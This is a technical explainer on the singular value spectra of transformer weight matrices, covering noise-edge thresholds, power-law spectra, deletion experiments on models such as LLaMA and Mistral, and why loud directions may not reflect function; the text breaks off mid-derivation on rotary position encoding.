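# Loud bands in transformer weights: what the largest singular values say about learned behaviour

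## Singular values, energy and the question about the loud band

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Most of what it learns in training is stored in a few hundred large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another, greatly enlarging inputs that point in some directions and nearly wiping out inputs that point in others. Linear algebra offers a standard way to rank these directions from strongest to weakest. In trained models, a small group at the top is often much stronger than the rest, and "loud band" is an informal name for that group.

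It is an open question whether the loud band holds what the model has learned to do. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) sets out to locate the critical parts of a transformer from its trained weights alone. If strength were a reliable guide to importance, that would only require sorting the singular values by size. But a singular value describes one matrix, while behaviour depends on the whole model running on real text, so a large singular value is not enough to show that a direction matters to behaviour.

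### What the weight matrices read and write

For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights, this vector has 4,096 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it through one matrix multiplication and adds its result back through another.

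Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer contains several heads, which work in parallel on small vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries. Within a head, the query and key matrices read from the residual stream, and the match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much the first token draws on the second. The value matrix reads out the information the head will pass along, and the attention-output matrix writes it back to the stream.

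Feed-forward layers treat each token separately. An up-projection reads the residual stream into a hidden layer, a nonlinear function acts there, and a down-projection writes the result back. Many recent models add a gate projection, which also reads from the stream and multiplies the output of the up-projection. Counting the attention matrices, each block has up to seven kinds of matrix, five that read and two that write, and their loud bands may not serve the same function.

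The individual entries of a weight matrix depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream, so looking for large entries is not a reliable way to find strong directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that, normalisation steps aside, one could rotate the residual stream and every matrix attached to it to match without changing the model's behaviour. This would change every individual entry but preserve the ranking of directions by strength.

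### The decomposition, worked on a small matrix

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u that v maps to, and a stretching factor σ. It takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. The v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the u's. Each pair of v and u is called a singular direction, and σ is its singular value. The spectrum is the full list of singular values from largest to smallest.

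Suppose W is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its input directions are the eigenvectors of the transpose of W times W, which is the matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). These eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values of W are the square roots of those eigenvalues, about 6.71 and 2.24. Multiplying each input direction by W and rescaling the result to length one gives the corresponding output direction.

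| | Input direction | Output direction | Singular value | Energy | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 3)/√10 | 6.71 | 45 | 90% |
| Second | (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −1)/√10 | 2.24 | 5 | 10% |

Energy is the square of a singular value. The energies add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, here 9 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 50. If inputs were equally likely to point in any direction, a singular direction's share of the energy would also be its share of the average squared output. Real inputs to a layer are far from evenly spread, which causes many of the problems discussed later.

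Deletion means setting chosen singular values to zero and rebuilding the matrix, without retraining. Deleting the second direction above leaves rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). Deleting the first leaves rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). These two matrices add up to the original.

The nine-to-one split isn't obvious from the entries 3, 0, 4 and 5, and the same holds at full size. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) shows that a histogram of the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, looks like an ordinary bell curve. A matrix of random numbers drawn from a bell curve would have a compact spectrum of a known shape. The singular values of GPT-2's matrices instead fall off as a power law, with a sharp drop at the end. The structure is therefore in how the entries line up with each other, which a histogram doesn't show.

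The first step is to choose which matrix to decompose. Queries and keys affect the model only through their product, and the loudest directions of a product can differ from those of its factors. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) distinguish the product from its factors throughout. In the models they study, the product also changes with the distance between the two tokens because of how those models encode position, so each head has a family of product spectra.

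### Measuring how concentrated a spectrum is

Two summary numbers recur in this literature. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the largest energy. The participation ratio is the square of the total energy divided by the sum of the squared energies. Both equal k when k directions share the energy equally and the rest have none, so each is a rough count of the directions that contribute substantially to the total energy. For the small matrix above, stable rank is 50/45, or 1.11, and the participation ratio is 2,500/2,050, or 1.22.

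Such numbers need a baseline. A square random matrix of width 4,096 has a stable rank of about 1,024 and a participation ratio of about 2,048, so even pure noise falls well short of the full 4,096. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports stable ranks drastically smaller than the matrix dimension in two older language models, Phi-2 and GPT-J. A quarter of the dimension is the fairer thing to compare them with. Against any baseline, though, some attention heads are very concentrated. For the query-key products of Llama-3.1-8B, Shihab and colleagues found a median participation ratio of 6.2, in heads with 128 dimensions. (That median covers only the layers that passed their statistical checks.)

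When either measure is low, something is loud, but the remaining directions may still hold much of the energy. Suppose one direction has singular value 10 and a hundred others have singular value 1. Half of the energy lies outside the top direction, yet stable rank is 2 and the participation ratio is about 4. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid stable rank when the aim is compression, since it can be near one while many directions remain active. The paper instead uses an entropy-based measure, which is about 89 in this example.

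The same name can also refer to different formulas, so figures from different papers are comparable only when the formulas match. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) applies both measures to covariance matrices and squares the eigenvalues in its stable rank. If the energies 45 and 5 were those eigenvalues, its stable rank would be 1.01, while the definition above gives 1.11.

### Loud band, bulk and quiet end

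The loud band is the group of directions with the largest singular values, chosen by a stated rule. The bulk is the dense middle of the spectrum, which often resembles the spectrum of a random matrix. The quiet end is the group with the smallest singular values. "Quiet" refers only to size, and these directions can still be important, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports for the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores.

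Published work rarely uses the term "loud band". Shihab and colleagues refer to the upper tail, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, refer to spectral outliers, and others refer to spikes. The rules for choosing directions differ even more. Shihab and colleagues take the top 1% of active directions. Dewage and colleagues take every direction above the noise edge, which is the largest singular value expected of a random matrix of the same shape and variance. By their estimate of that edge, an average of 1,519 of the 4,096 query directions in a layer of LLaMA-2-7B qualify. These make up 37% of the directions and hold 87.8% of the energy, so it is hard to call them a small group. A claim about "the outliers" in one paper may therefore not apply to "the tail" in another.

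Even under the narrower rule, the loud band holds much of the energy. In the layers that Shihab and colleagues edited, the top 1% of directions held between 30.9% and 41.3% of the energy, depending on the model, while the lowest 1% held less than 0.1%. In a random matrix, the largest energy is at most about four times the average, so the top 1% could hold only about 4%. Shihab and colleagues chose layers partly for their top-heavy spectra, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the gap is too wide for that choice to explain all of it.

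"Band" also has other meanings in related work. Dewage and colleagues also map individual entries of unusual size, find that they line up in rows or columns, and call these row-bands and column-bands. Those bands are positions in the matrix, whereas a loud singular direction generally mixes all the rows and columns and can exist without any row standing out. For example, in a matrix of ones, every row is the same and a single direction holds all the energy. In signal processing, a band is a range of frequencies, but the singular directions of a weight matrix have no frequency and are ordered only by strength. The sense used here has a precedent in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024), which divides the singular directions of a model's embedding and unembedding matrices into bands and filters them out in groups.

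### Three claims, and a rival view

The statement "the loud band carries the functional content" combines three claims, and different experiments bear on each. Functional content here means the part of the weights that the model's behaviour depends on.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of neural networks, defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. To test whether the loud band is necessary, researchers delete it and measure the damage. One common measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probability to the tokens that actually come next (a model that splits its probability evenly between ten tokens has a perplexity of ten). Others are scores on question-answering or arithmetic benchmarks. Some researchers repeat the test after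 fine-tuning, a further round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task or style, because the result may change.

The loud band is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives on that band alone. Testing this means deleting the bulk and the quiet end, rather than the loud band, and seeing what still works. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against inferring necessity from sufficiency. If two layers do the same job, either may be enough and neither is needed. Necessity doesn't imply sufficiency either, because a model can collapse without its loud band and still depend heavily on the rest of the spectrum.

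Specificity is the claim that deleting the loud band affects behaviour more than an equally large edit elsewhere. This claim is easy to leave untested, but a necessity result means little without it. Deleting the top k directions removes more energy than deleting any other k, by construction, and large edits can break a network. A collapse after deletion might therefore reflect only the size of the edit. A matched control tests for this by making an edit of equal size in other directions.

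Dewage and colleagues match their control deletions to the outlier deletion by count, removing as many directions from the bulk as they had classed as outliers, or a set fraction of that number. In the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, the entire bulk holds only about 12% of the energy, so no deletion from it could come close to the 88% removed with the outliers. Shihab and colleagues match their controls more closely. One control subtracts a matrix with the same singular values as the deleted part but random directions, so the two edits have the same rank, total energy and largest stretch. Another adds a random disturbance outside the loud band, scaled until the layer's activations and the model's output scores vary about as much as they do after the deletion.

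Experience with attention heads suggests that specificity is the hardest of the three to establish. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) switches off the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time on a copying task. Five had an effect that beat random and same-layer controls and held up on fresh data, but even for those five, the damage was not robustly confined to the copying task. Specificity in this narrower sense, affecting one behaviour and not others, also matters for loud bands, because a component can simply matter for fluent text in general, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out. A claim about a loud band therefore has to name a behaviour before anyone can test it, since a band that matters for all fluent text could pass all three tests on perplexity and reveal very little about, say, how a model learned to refuse dangerous requests.

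The rival view is that much of the loud band is incidental variance, meaning energy in the weights that one could remove or redistribute with little change in behaviour. For example, if every input to the small matrix pointed along (1, −1), the direction with 90% of the energy would contribute nothing, and deleting it would not change the output. A loud direction could also produce output that has no effect on a later layer.

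*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, gives this some support by analogy. It decomposes a one-layer transformer into "virtual weights", the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another. The strongest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Weights that help the model and weights that hurt it turned up at every magnitude, and removing the 70% with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only 0.01 nats. A large weight in that model is therefore not necessarily a useful one. But virtual weights are not singular values, and a one-layer model may differ from one with thirty-two layers, so the result makes incidental variance plausible in large models without showing that it is common there.

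The two views are partly compatible. The later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* treats a random matrix as containing no information and departures from it as evidence of learning. Someone who believes in incidental variance can accept that training made the loud band, and made it for a reason, but still doubt that the finished model uses it. Evidence that training left a mark can come from the weights alone, but testing whether the model uses that mark requires running the model.

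## How a loud band is identified

Identifying what training changed in a weight matrix requires a baseline for the untrained matrix. The usual baseline is a matrix of random numbers, because most models start training from independent random entries. A direction is a candidate for the loud band if its singular value is larger than expected in a random matrix. Other rules do not use a noise model and instead take a fixed share of the directions or fit a curve to the largest singular values.

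### The noise edge

Take a matrix whose sides have lengths m and n, with m the longer, and whose entries are independent, with mean zero and the same standard deviation s. As such a matrix grows with its proportions fixed, its singular values settle into a known shape, the Marchenko-Pastur law. They all fall between two edges:

lower edge = s(√m − √n), upper edge = s(√m + √n)

The upper one is the noise edge. To get the density between them, let q be n/m and let x be a direction's energy divided by ms². Then

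f(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πqx), with x₊ = (1 + √q)² and x₋ = (1 − √q)²

*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) gives the edge for singular values, while *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) gives it for energies, so the second formula is the square of the first.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise singular values run from 0 to 2.56. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with the same standard deviation, they run from 0.64 to 1.92. The noise spectrum therefore depends on the matrix's shape, and *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) treats this as a source of error in comparisons between layers of different shapes.

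The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix, the largest singular value produced by noise varies around the edge, so Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, raise the threshold until pure noise should exceed it only one time in ten. For a square matrix of width 4,096, this raises the squared edge by about a tenth of a percent. Finite size is therefore a minor problem in large language models, and the assumptions about the entries are a bigger one.

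### Signals that stay hidden

Suppose that training adds one learned direction, with singular value θ, to a noise matrix. One might expect it to show up once θ passes the noise edge. In fact, it shows up earlier, because the noise adds to its strength, but below a certain strength it leaves no visible outlier at all. This limit is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold, after the three mathematicians who found it. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, give it for rectangular matrices. In the units above, the direction separates from the bulk when

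θ > s(mn)^¼

and its observed singular value is then √((θ² + ms²)(θ² + ns²)) / θ. For a square matrix, the threshold is exactly half the noise edge. The table continues the example with width 4,096 and standard deviation 0.02. Overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the observed direction and the true one, from a formula that Nishikawa and colleagues take from earlier work.

| True singular value | Observed singular value | Overlap with the true direction |
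|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none outside the bulk | 0 |
| 1.28 (threshold) | 2.56 (noise edge) | 0 |
| 1.92 | 2.77 | 0.56 |
| 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.75 |
| 3.84 | 4.27 | 0.89 |

A direction below the edge may still contain something the model learned, and a direction just above the edge may be largely noise. The overlap formula is accurate for matrices of modest size. Nishikawa and colleagues planted two signals in random matrices and averaged the overlaps over 100 draws. For 100 by 200 matrices, the measured overlaps were 0.940 and 0.859, against predictions of 0.939 and 0.860.

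These formulas assume a handful of signals in a very large matrix. Forner and colleagues study the case where the number of signals grows with the matrix, and find that the signals then reshape the bulk and must be stronger to separate from it. The extra energy required grows with the cube root of the share of directions that carry signal. If 1% of the directions in a square matrix carry equally strong signals, the leading term of their formula raises the threshold energy by about half. A trained transformer layer presumably contains many learned directions, so the single-signal threshold is probably too low for it.

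A cut-off above the edge is better for reconstructing the learned part, because directions just above the edge are so noisy that keeping them adds more error than it removes. *Spectral Unforgetting* uses a cut-off that David Donoho and Matan Gavish derived to minimise reconstruction error. For a square matrix with known noise, this cut-off lies about 15% above the edge. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), which applies a noise edge to the updates of the training algorithm Muon, warns that the edge does not separate signal from noise exactly and does not justify discarding what lies below it.

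### Estimating the noise

The noise edge is proportional to s, which is unknown for a trained matrix. The standard deviation of all the entries overestimates s because it includes the learned part. For training updates, the Muon paper compares two halves of the same batch of data and treats the difference as noise. A finished weight matrix has no second sample to compare, so researchers usually estimate s from the part of the spectrum they believe is random.

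Nishikawa and colleagues compare two such methods on small image classifiers. One matches the middle of the observed spectrum to the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the other smooths the spectrum and fits the law's curve to it. In the first layer of one network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, the two methods counted 226 and 260 outliers out of 1,024 directions. In a layer of another network, they counted 138 and 117, so neither method is always stricter. When all the layers of the second network were compressed, it classified 76.3% of test images correctly with either method. The count of outliers can therefore be uncertain by about 15% even when the difference hardly affects the model's accuracy.

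Cruder estimates increase the uncertainty. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) applies a noise edge to a network's activations and sets the noise variance at a chosen quantile of the spectrum. The quantile controls how much of the network is removed. Values near the median gave the best balance of size and accuracy, and higher ones removed too much.

If some rows or columns have larger entries than others, pure noise can cross the edge, and a better estimate of s doesn't fix this. *Blind Noise Equalization for Large Data Matrices under General Variance Profiles* (2026) simulates noise with ten exceptional rows and ten exceptional columns, which may create up to 20 large eigenvalues without any signal. In one of its tests, an earlier correction method still left 93 noise eigenvalues above the edge. Transformer weights are also uneven. Dewage and colleagues flag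 a column when its norm is more than four standard deviations above the average. In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrix column that multiplies entry 2,533 of the residual stream meets this threshold in all 32 layers. That column may well reflect something learned, but a noise edge that assumes equal variance doesn't distinguish a loud column from a pattern across many columns.

The edge that separates noise from outliers is different for a product of matrices than for a single matrix. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post still in progress, simulates query-key products by multiplying random matrices with GPT-2's dimensions. The largest values lie beyond the edge for a single random matrix, so applying the usual formula would misclassify noise as outliers. Compared with the simulated baseline, one head in layer 7 looks almost random, while one in layer 1 has eigenvalues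 well above the bulk. In a few heads, the bulk has widened until it begins to merge with the outliers, leaving no clear gap in which to set a threshold.

### Spectra without a gap

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory called heavy-tailed self-regularization around spectra of that kind. It holds that training usually stretches the upper part of the spectrum into a power law, rather than leaving a random bulk with a few spikes above it. In the power law, the density of directions with energy λ falls as λ^(−α). The exponent α describes the whole tail, and a smaller α means that more of the energy is concentrated in the loudest directions.

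*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) explains how to interpret a layer's exponent under the theory. A layer with an exponent above about 5 or 6 is close to random, possibly with some spikes. A layer with an exponent between 2 and about 5 or 6 has learned correlations and usually generalises well. The ideal exponent is 2, and anything lower suggests overfitting.

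A power law has no natural boundary between loud and ordinary directions. At α = 2, the second-largest energy is about half of the largest, the third is about a third, and so on. The 50th and 51st differ by only 2%, so neither is a clear place to end the band. The point where the fitted tail starts is weak evidence of a boundary, because WeightWatcher, the software that Prakash and Martin use, picks whichever starting point gives the closest fit. They note that the fit is very sensitive to this choice, and that starting too high gives too large an exponent.

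Prakash and Martin tested the exponent on grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but only much later does well on new data. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. The average exponent of two layers was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 when test accuracy peaked and 1.1 after test accuracy collapsed late in training. The exponent therefore tracked the network's behaviour, though it was still above the ideal value when accuracy peaked. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, the power law ran through the entire spectrum, so there was no separate tail. They also report an unusual number of layers with exponents below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and treat this as a warning sign. Both models are capable, however, so an exponent below 2 may not mean the same thing at that scale as it did in the digit network.

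Not every trained network has a power-law tail. Nishikawa and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier of an older and much smaller kind than a language model, on CIFAR-10. They tested its fully connected layers and rejected the power law. The two pictures can also describe the same matrix. Forner and colleagues calculate the spectrum that results when noise is mixed with many signals whose strengths follow a power law. A smooth tail could therefore consist of learned directions that noise has blurred together.

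### Fixed shares

The simplest rule is to take a fixed share of the directions, such as the top 10% by singular value, or the top 1% that Shihab and colleagues use. This requires no estimate of the noise and no assumption about the shape of the spectrum. Because the number of directions is set in advance, it is also easy to delete the same number elsewhere as a control.

A fixed-share rule finds a loud band in every matrix, even one of pure noise. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, the top tenth of directions in a square noise matrix holds about 31% of the energy. The number of directions the rule selects also depends on the size of the matrix. One percent of a 4,096-wide matrix is 41 directions, but 1% of a 128-dimensional attention head is a single direction, so if the head has three strong directions, two of them end up in the comparison group. A cutoff at the noise edge adapts to each matrix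 but depends on a model of the noise, so it is useful to check whether a finding holds under both rules.

### Shuffling the entries

Another test compares the matrix's spectrum with that of a copy whose entries have all been shuffled at random. Shuffling keeps the values of the entries but destroys any pattern in their arrangement. If an outlier disappears, it came from the arrangement. If the shuffled matrix still has an outlier, the values alone are enough to produce one.

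A few huge weights can produce an outlier singular value. In a square matrix of width 4,096, a single entry is enough once it reaches about 64 standard deviations. A small shift in the average entry can also produce an outlier, because adding a constant to every entry adds a single direction to the matrix, and shuffling the entries doesn't remove it. At that width, the shift need only be about 1/64 of a standard deviation, which would be invisible in a histogram.

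Prakash and Martin call outliers that survive shuffling "correlation traps" and attribute them to such shifts in the mean. In their digit network, neither of the two layers had any traps before test accuracy collapsed. Afterwards, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small during training) and 2 with it. The collapse was also much milder with weight decay. Some of the loudest structure in the weights therefore accompanied a failure to generalise, so an outlier produced by training does not necessarily help the model.

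Shuffling can make an outlier that came only from uneven variance look like a learned pattern, because it scatters a loud row or column across the whole matrix and the outlier disappears from the shuffled spectrum. Shuffling within each row, and separately within each column, would help to tell the two apart. Shuffling the whole matrix also spreads the loud band's energy over every entry, which raises the apparent noise. If the loud band holds half of the energy, the edge of the shuffled spectrum is about 41% higher than the edge of the remaining noise, and weaker learned directions can fall below the shuffled edge.

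### Why single directions are unstable

Each of these rules sorts directions by singular value. Weyl's inequality guarantees that when a matrix changes, no singular value moves by more than the largest singular value of the change. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses this to show which correlations between words stand out from sampling noise. The directions can be less stable, because how far they turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between neighbouring singular values.

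The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the two axes as its singular directions. Changing both zeros to 0.01 moves the singular values only slightly, to 1.016 and 0.994, but turns both directions by about 32 degrees. If the first singular value had been 2, the same change would have turned them by about half a degree. In both cases, the two directions still span the same plane.

When neighbouring singular values are close, a little further training or rounding of the weights can mix their directions while barely changing the matrix. A statement about "the 30th direction" of a layer is therefore safe only if there is a clear gap on both sides of its singular value. Otherwise, the directions in the group should be treated as a subspace, the set of all their linear combinations, and two matrices should be compared by the angles between their subspaces. A subspace is also unstable if the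 cutoff that defines it falls where the spectrum has no gap, because directions near the cutoff can move in or out of it. Any cutoff in a power-law spectrum has this problem, as does any cutoff inside the noise bulk.

### From threshold to deletion in eleven models

*Spectral Outliers*, by Dewage and colleagues, applies the noise-edge approach to the attention matrices of 11 transformers, ranging from BERT-base, with 768-entry vectors, to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with 4,096. For each matrix, they estimate the noise variance by dividing the median energy by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side divided by the shorter. They then compute the noise edge from this estimate.

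Query matrices generally had the most outliers. The contrast was largest in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so its key and value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096. Its value matrices had an average of 219 outliers, compared with 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B, where each query head has its own value head. Dewage and colleagues conclude that grouped-query attention spreads the learned structure of value matrices over many directions.

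Setting the outliers to zero in all four attention matrices of every layer of Mistral-7B removed 112,458 directions. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, fell from 0.814 to 0.256. It fell from 0.627 to 0.269 on MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, and from 0.823 to 0.508 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge. Guessing would score 0.25 on HellaSwag and MMLU and 0.5 on PIQA.

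Control deletions, which removed random directions from the bulk, did less damage than deleting the outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing as many random directions as there were outliers lowered HellaSwag from 0.760 to 0.710 and MMLU from 0.458 to 0.329. In LLaMA-1-7B, removing three-quarters as many lowered HellaSwag by less than one point and MMLU by six. The comparison is weaker evidence for the outliers' importance than it appears, because the outliers were deleted only from Mistral-7B and the random directions only from LLaMA models.

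Removing 7,013 bulk directions from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, about 219 per layer, lowered its MMLU score from 0.660 to 0.254, whereas removing nearly seven times as many from the attention-output matrices lowered it only to 0.606.

Dewage and colleagues also deleted individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero. In LLaMA-3-8B, zeroing 234,239 such weights in the key matrices lowered the MMLU score by 21.8 points, while zeroing 883,337 in the query matrices lowered it by 17.2. These counts don't match the paper's table of large weights, which lists 49,133 for the queries. That figure is the average of 1,535 spectral outliers per layer multiplied by 32 layers, so the table appears to relabel the spectral outlier counts as large weights. The paper's claim that queries and attention outputs hold 85 to 93% of the large weights under grouped-query attention therefore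 seems to be based on the spectral threshold too. By the deletion counts, large weights make up roughly 0.17% of the entries in both the key and query matrices of LLaMA-3-8B.

### The same threshold on pure noise

A noise edge should flag almost nothing in a matrix of pure noise. Dewage and colleagues don't report this check, but it can be done with only their variance formula and the Marchenko-Pastur law. The calculation below assumes the standard form of the edge, which is the estimated variance times (1 + √γ)². The reported counts are consistent with this form. If γ were inverted, for example, the rule would flag at least half of the directions in any 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, and the paper reports far fewer.

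The threshold fails the check because it estimates the noise variance by dividing the median energy by 1 + γ. That would be right if the median noise energy lay midway between the two edges, but in a square noise matrix most energies cluster near zero, and the median is about a third of that midpoint. The estimated variance is then about a third of the true one, so the rule flags every direction with more than twice the median energy, while the true edge is at about six times the median. The paper describes its formula as approximate and the difference as slight. The error shrinks for long, narrow matrices but is large for square ones.

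| Matrix | Shape | Flagged in pure noise (calculated) | Flagged in the model (reported) | Energy share in pure noise (calculated) | Energy share in the model (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,288 | 1,519 | 72% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,288 | 1,392 | 72% | 79.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 | 341 | 25% | 75.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 | 219 | 25% | 43.1% |
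| Qwen2.5-1.5B value | 256 × 1,536 | 26 | 27 | 18% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B value | 128 × 896 | 11 | 13 | 15% | 15.6% |

About 31% of the directions in a square noise matrix are counted as outliers, so the count of 1,519 outliers in a LLaMA-2-7B query matrix is higher than the number of directions above the noise edge. Subtracting the 1,288 expected from noise doesn't give the right number, because the true edge is much higher than the outlier threshold and the published averages don't show how many directions exceed it. The energy shares show that the query matrices have more of their energy in the largest singular values than noise does, so a loud band exists, but its size is unknown. In the two smaller Qwen models, the value matrices are nearly indistinguishable from noise in both outlier count and energy share.

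The change in matrix shape is enough to account for the drop in outliers attributed to grouped-query attention. From LLaMA-2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B, the outlier count for value matrices falls by a factor of about six, but in pure noise the same change of shape lowers it by a factor of about nine. The value matrices have 59% more outliers than noise of the same shape in LLaMA-3-8B, and 8% more in LLaMA-2-7B. This doesn't establish that grouped-query attention increases outliers, since the two models also differ in their training and the threshold is wrong for both. Comparisons between matrices of the same shape are safer. LLaMA-3-8B has 341 outliers in its key matrices and 219 in its value matrices, and noise can't explain that difference because both have the same baseline.

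In the Mistral-7B experiment, the deletion was much broader than its description suggests. It removed 34% of all directions in the attention matrices, and the same rule would have removed about 28% from noise matrices of the same shapes. The accuracy scores still show that Mistral-7B can't do these tasks without the loudest third of its attention directions. But the deleted set contains both the true outliers and many directions below the noise edge, and the experiment can't show which of them the model needed.

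The threshold error doesn't weaken the value-matrix result in LLaMA-3-8B. Directions below an edge that is too low are also below the correct one, so the 7,013 deleted directions were all in the bulk, and deleting them still reduced MMLU to chance. The amount of energy removed may be part of the reason. The bulk of these value matrices holds 57% of the energy, and a random deletion of that size removes about 15% of the total, compared with about 8% for the attention-output deletion. Each value head also serves four query heads, so damage to it spreads further.

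The drop was uneven across tests, though. HellaSwag fell only to 0.649 and PIQA to 0.779. MMLU usually has the model choose a lettered answer, while the other two tests compare the probabilities of written-out endings, so the deletion may have damaged the model's ability to match answers to letters more than its knowledge. All four of MMLU's subject groups fell to about 25%, which fits that explanation. But the scores come from a single random choice of directions, and Dewage and colleagues recommend repeating such deletions with several random choices.

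## Why a direction can be loud in the weights and faint in the output

The noise edge, the power-law fit and the fixed share all sort the directions of one weight matrix by size. Size can be a poor guide to influence for two reasons. Weights with different spectra can compute the same function, and a direction adds to a layer's output only when the layer's inputs have a component along it.

### One function, many spectra

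In an attention head whose queries and keys have two entries each, the score that sets how much one token attends to another is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂. If we multiply the row of the query matrix that produces q₁ by 10 and divide the row of the key matrix that produces k₁ by 10, the first term becomes 10q₁ × k₁/10, so no score changes and the model behaves exactly as before. (In papers that transpose these matrices, the rows are columns.)

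The spectra do change. Suppose both matrices started as the identity, with singular values 1 and 1. The query matrix now has singular values 10 and 1, and the key matrix has 1 and 0.1. In each, the top direction holds 99% of the energy, up from 50%. The query matrix is loud along the first axis and the key matrix along the second, so ranking the axes by size gives one order for the query matrix and the reverse for the key matrix.

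*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the same trade also works for the value and attention-output matrices, and for the up- and down-projections of Llama-style feed-forward layers. Of the seven kinds of matrix in a block, only the gate projection has no partner matrix, because its output passes through a nonlinear function.

Normalisation adds a choice between decomposing the stored matrix and decomposing one that includes the normalisation gains. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. One can multiply these gains into the columns of the next matrix and set them all to 1, as Elhage and colleagues do in effect when they merge layer normalisation into neighbouring weights. If the stored matrix is the identity and the gains are 3 and 0.3, the stored matrix has no loud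 direction, but the top direction of the merged matrix holds 99% of the energy. It is usually better to decompose the merged matrix, since it includes everything that happens to the vector after rescaling. Absolute sizes are also hard to compare across models. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* attributes a five- to tenfold gap in weight size between model families to different normalisation conventions.

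Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state that if a measurement on internal representations changes when the weights change but the function doesn't, it is a property of the particular choice of weights and not of the model. By that standard, the singular values of a query matrix on its own are not a property of the model.

Despite this freedom, real spectra aren't arbitrary. The edit in the example raises the sum of squares of the two edited rows from 2 to about 100. Weight decay penalises that sum, so training with it favours pairs of matrices with fairly similar scales. The example proves that a single spectrum can be misleading, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

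### Products of matrices, and the effect of position

Decomposing products avoids the problem. Without position encoding, the score between tokens i and j is

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

where the x's are the tokens' vectors. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K matters. In the example, that product is the identity matrix both before and after the edit. The same holds for any invertible change to the queries that the keys undo. In a head with 128 entries, such a change has 16,384 free numbers, and none of them affects the product. Likewise, what a head writes to the residual stream depends on its value and output matrices only through W_O W_V.

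The query-key products also have loud directions. The low participation ratios that Shihab and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B were for these products, and *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* finds that they are more concentrated in larger models than in smaller ones, relative to head size. How a model divides scale between the two matrices therefore doesn't fully explain loud directions.

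Many recent models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which complicates this. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. For two tokens a distance Δ apart, the score becomes

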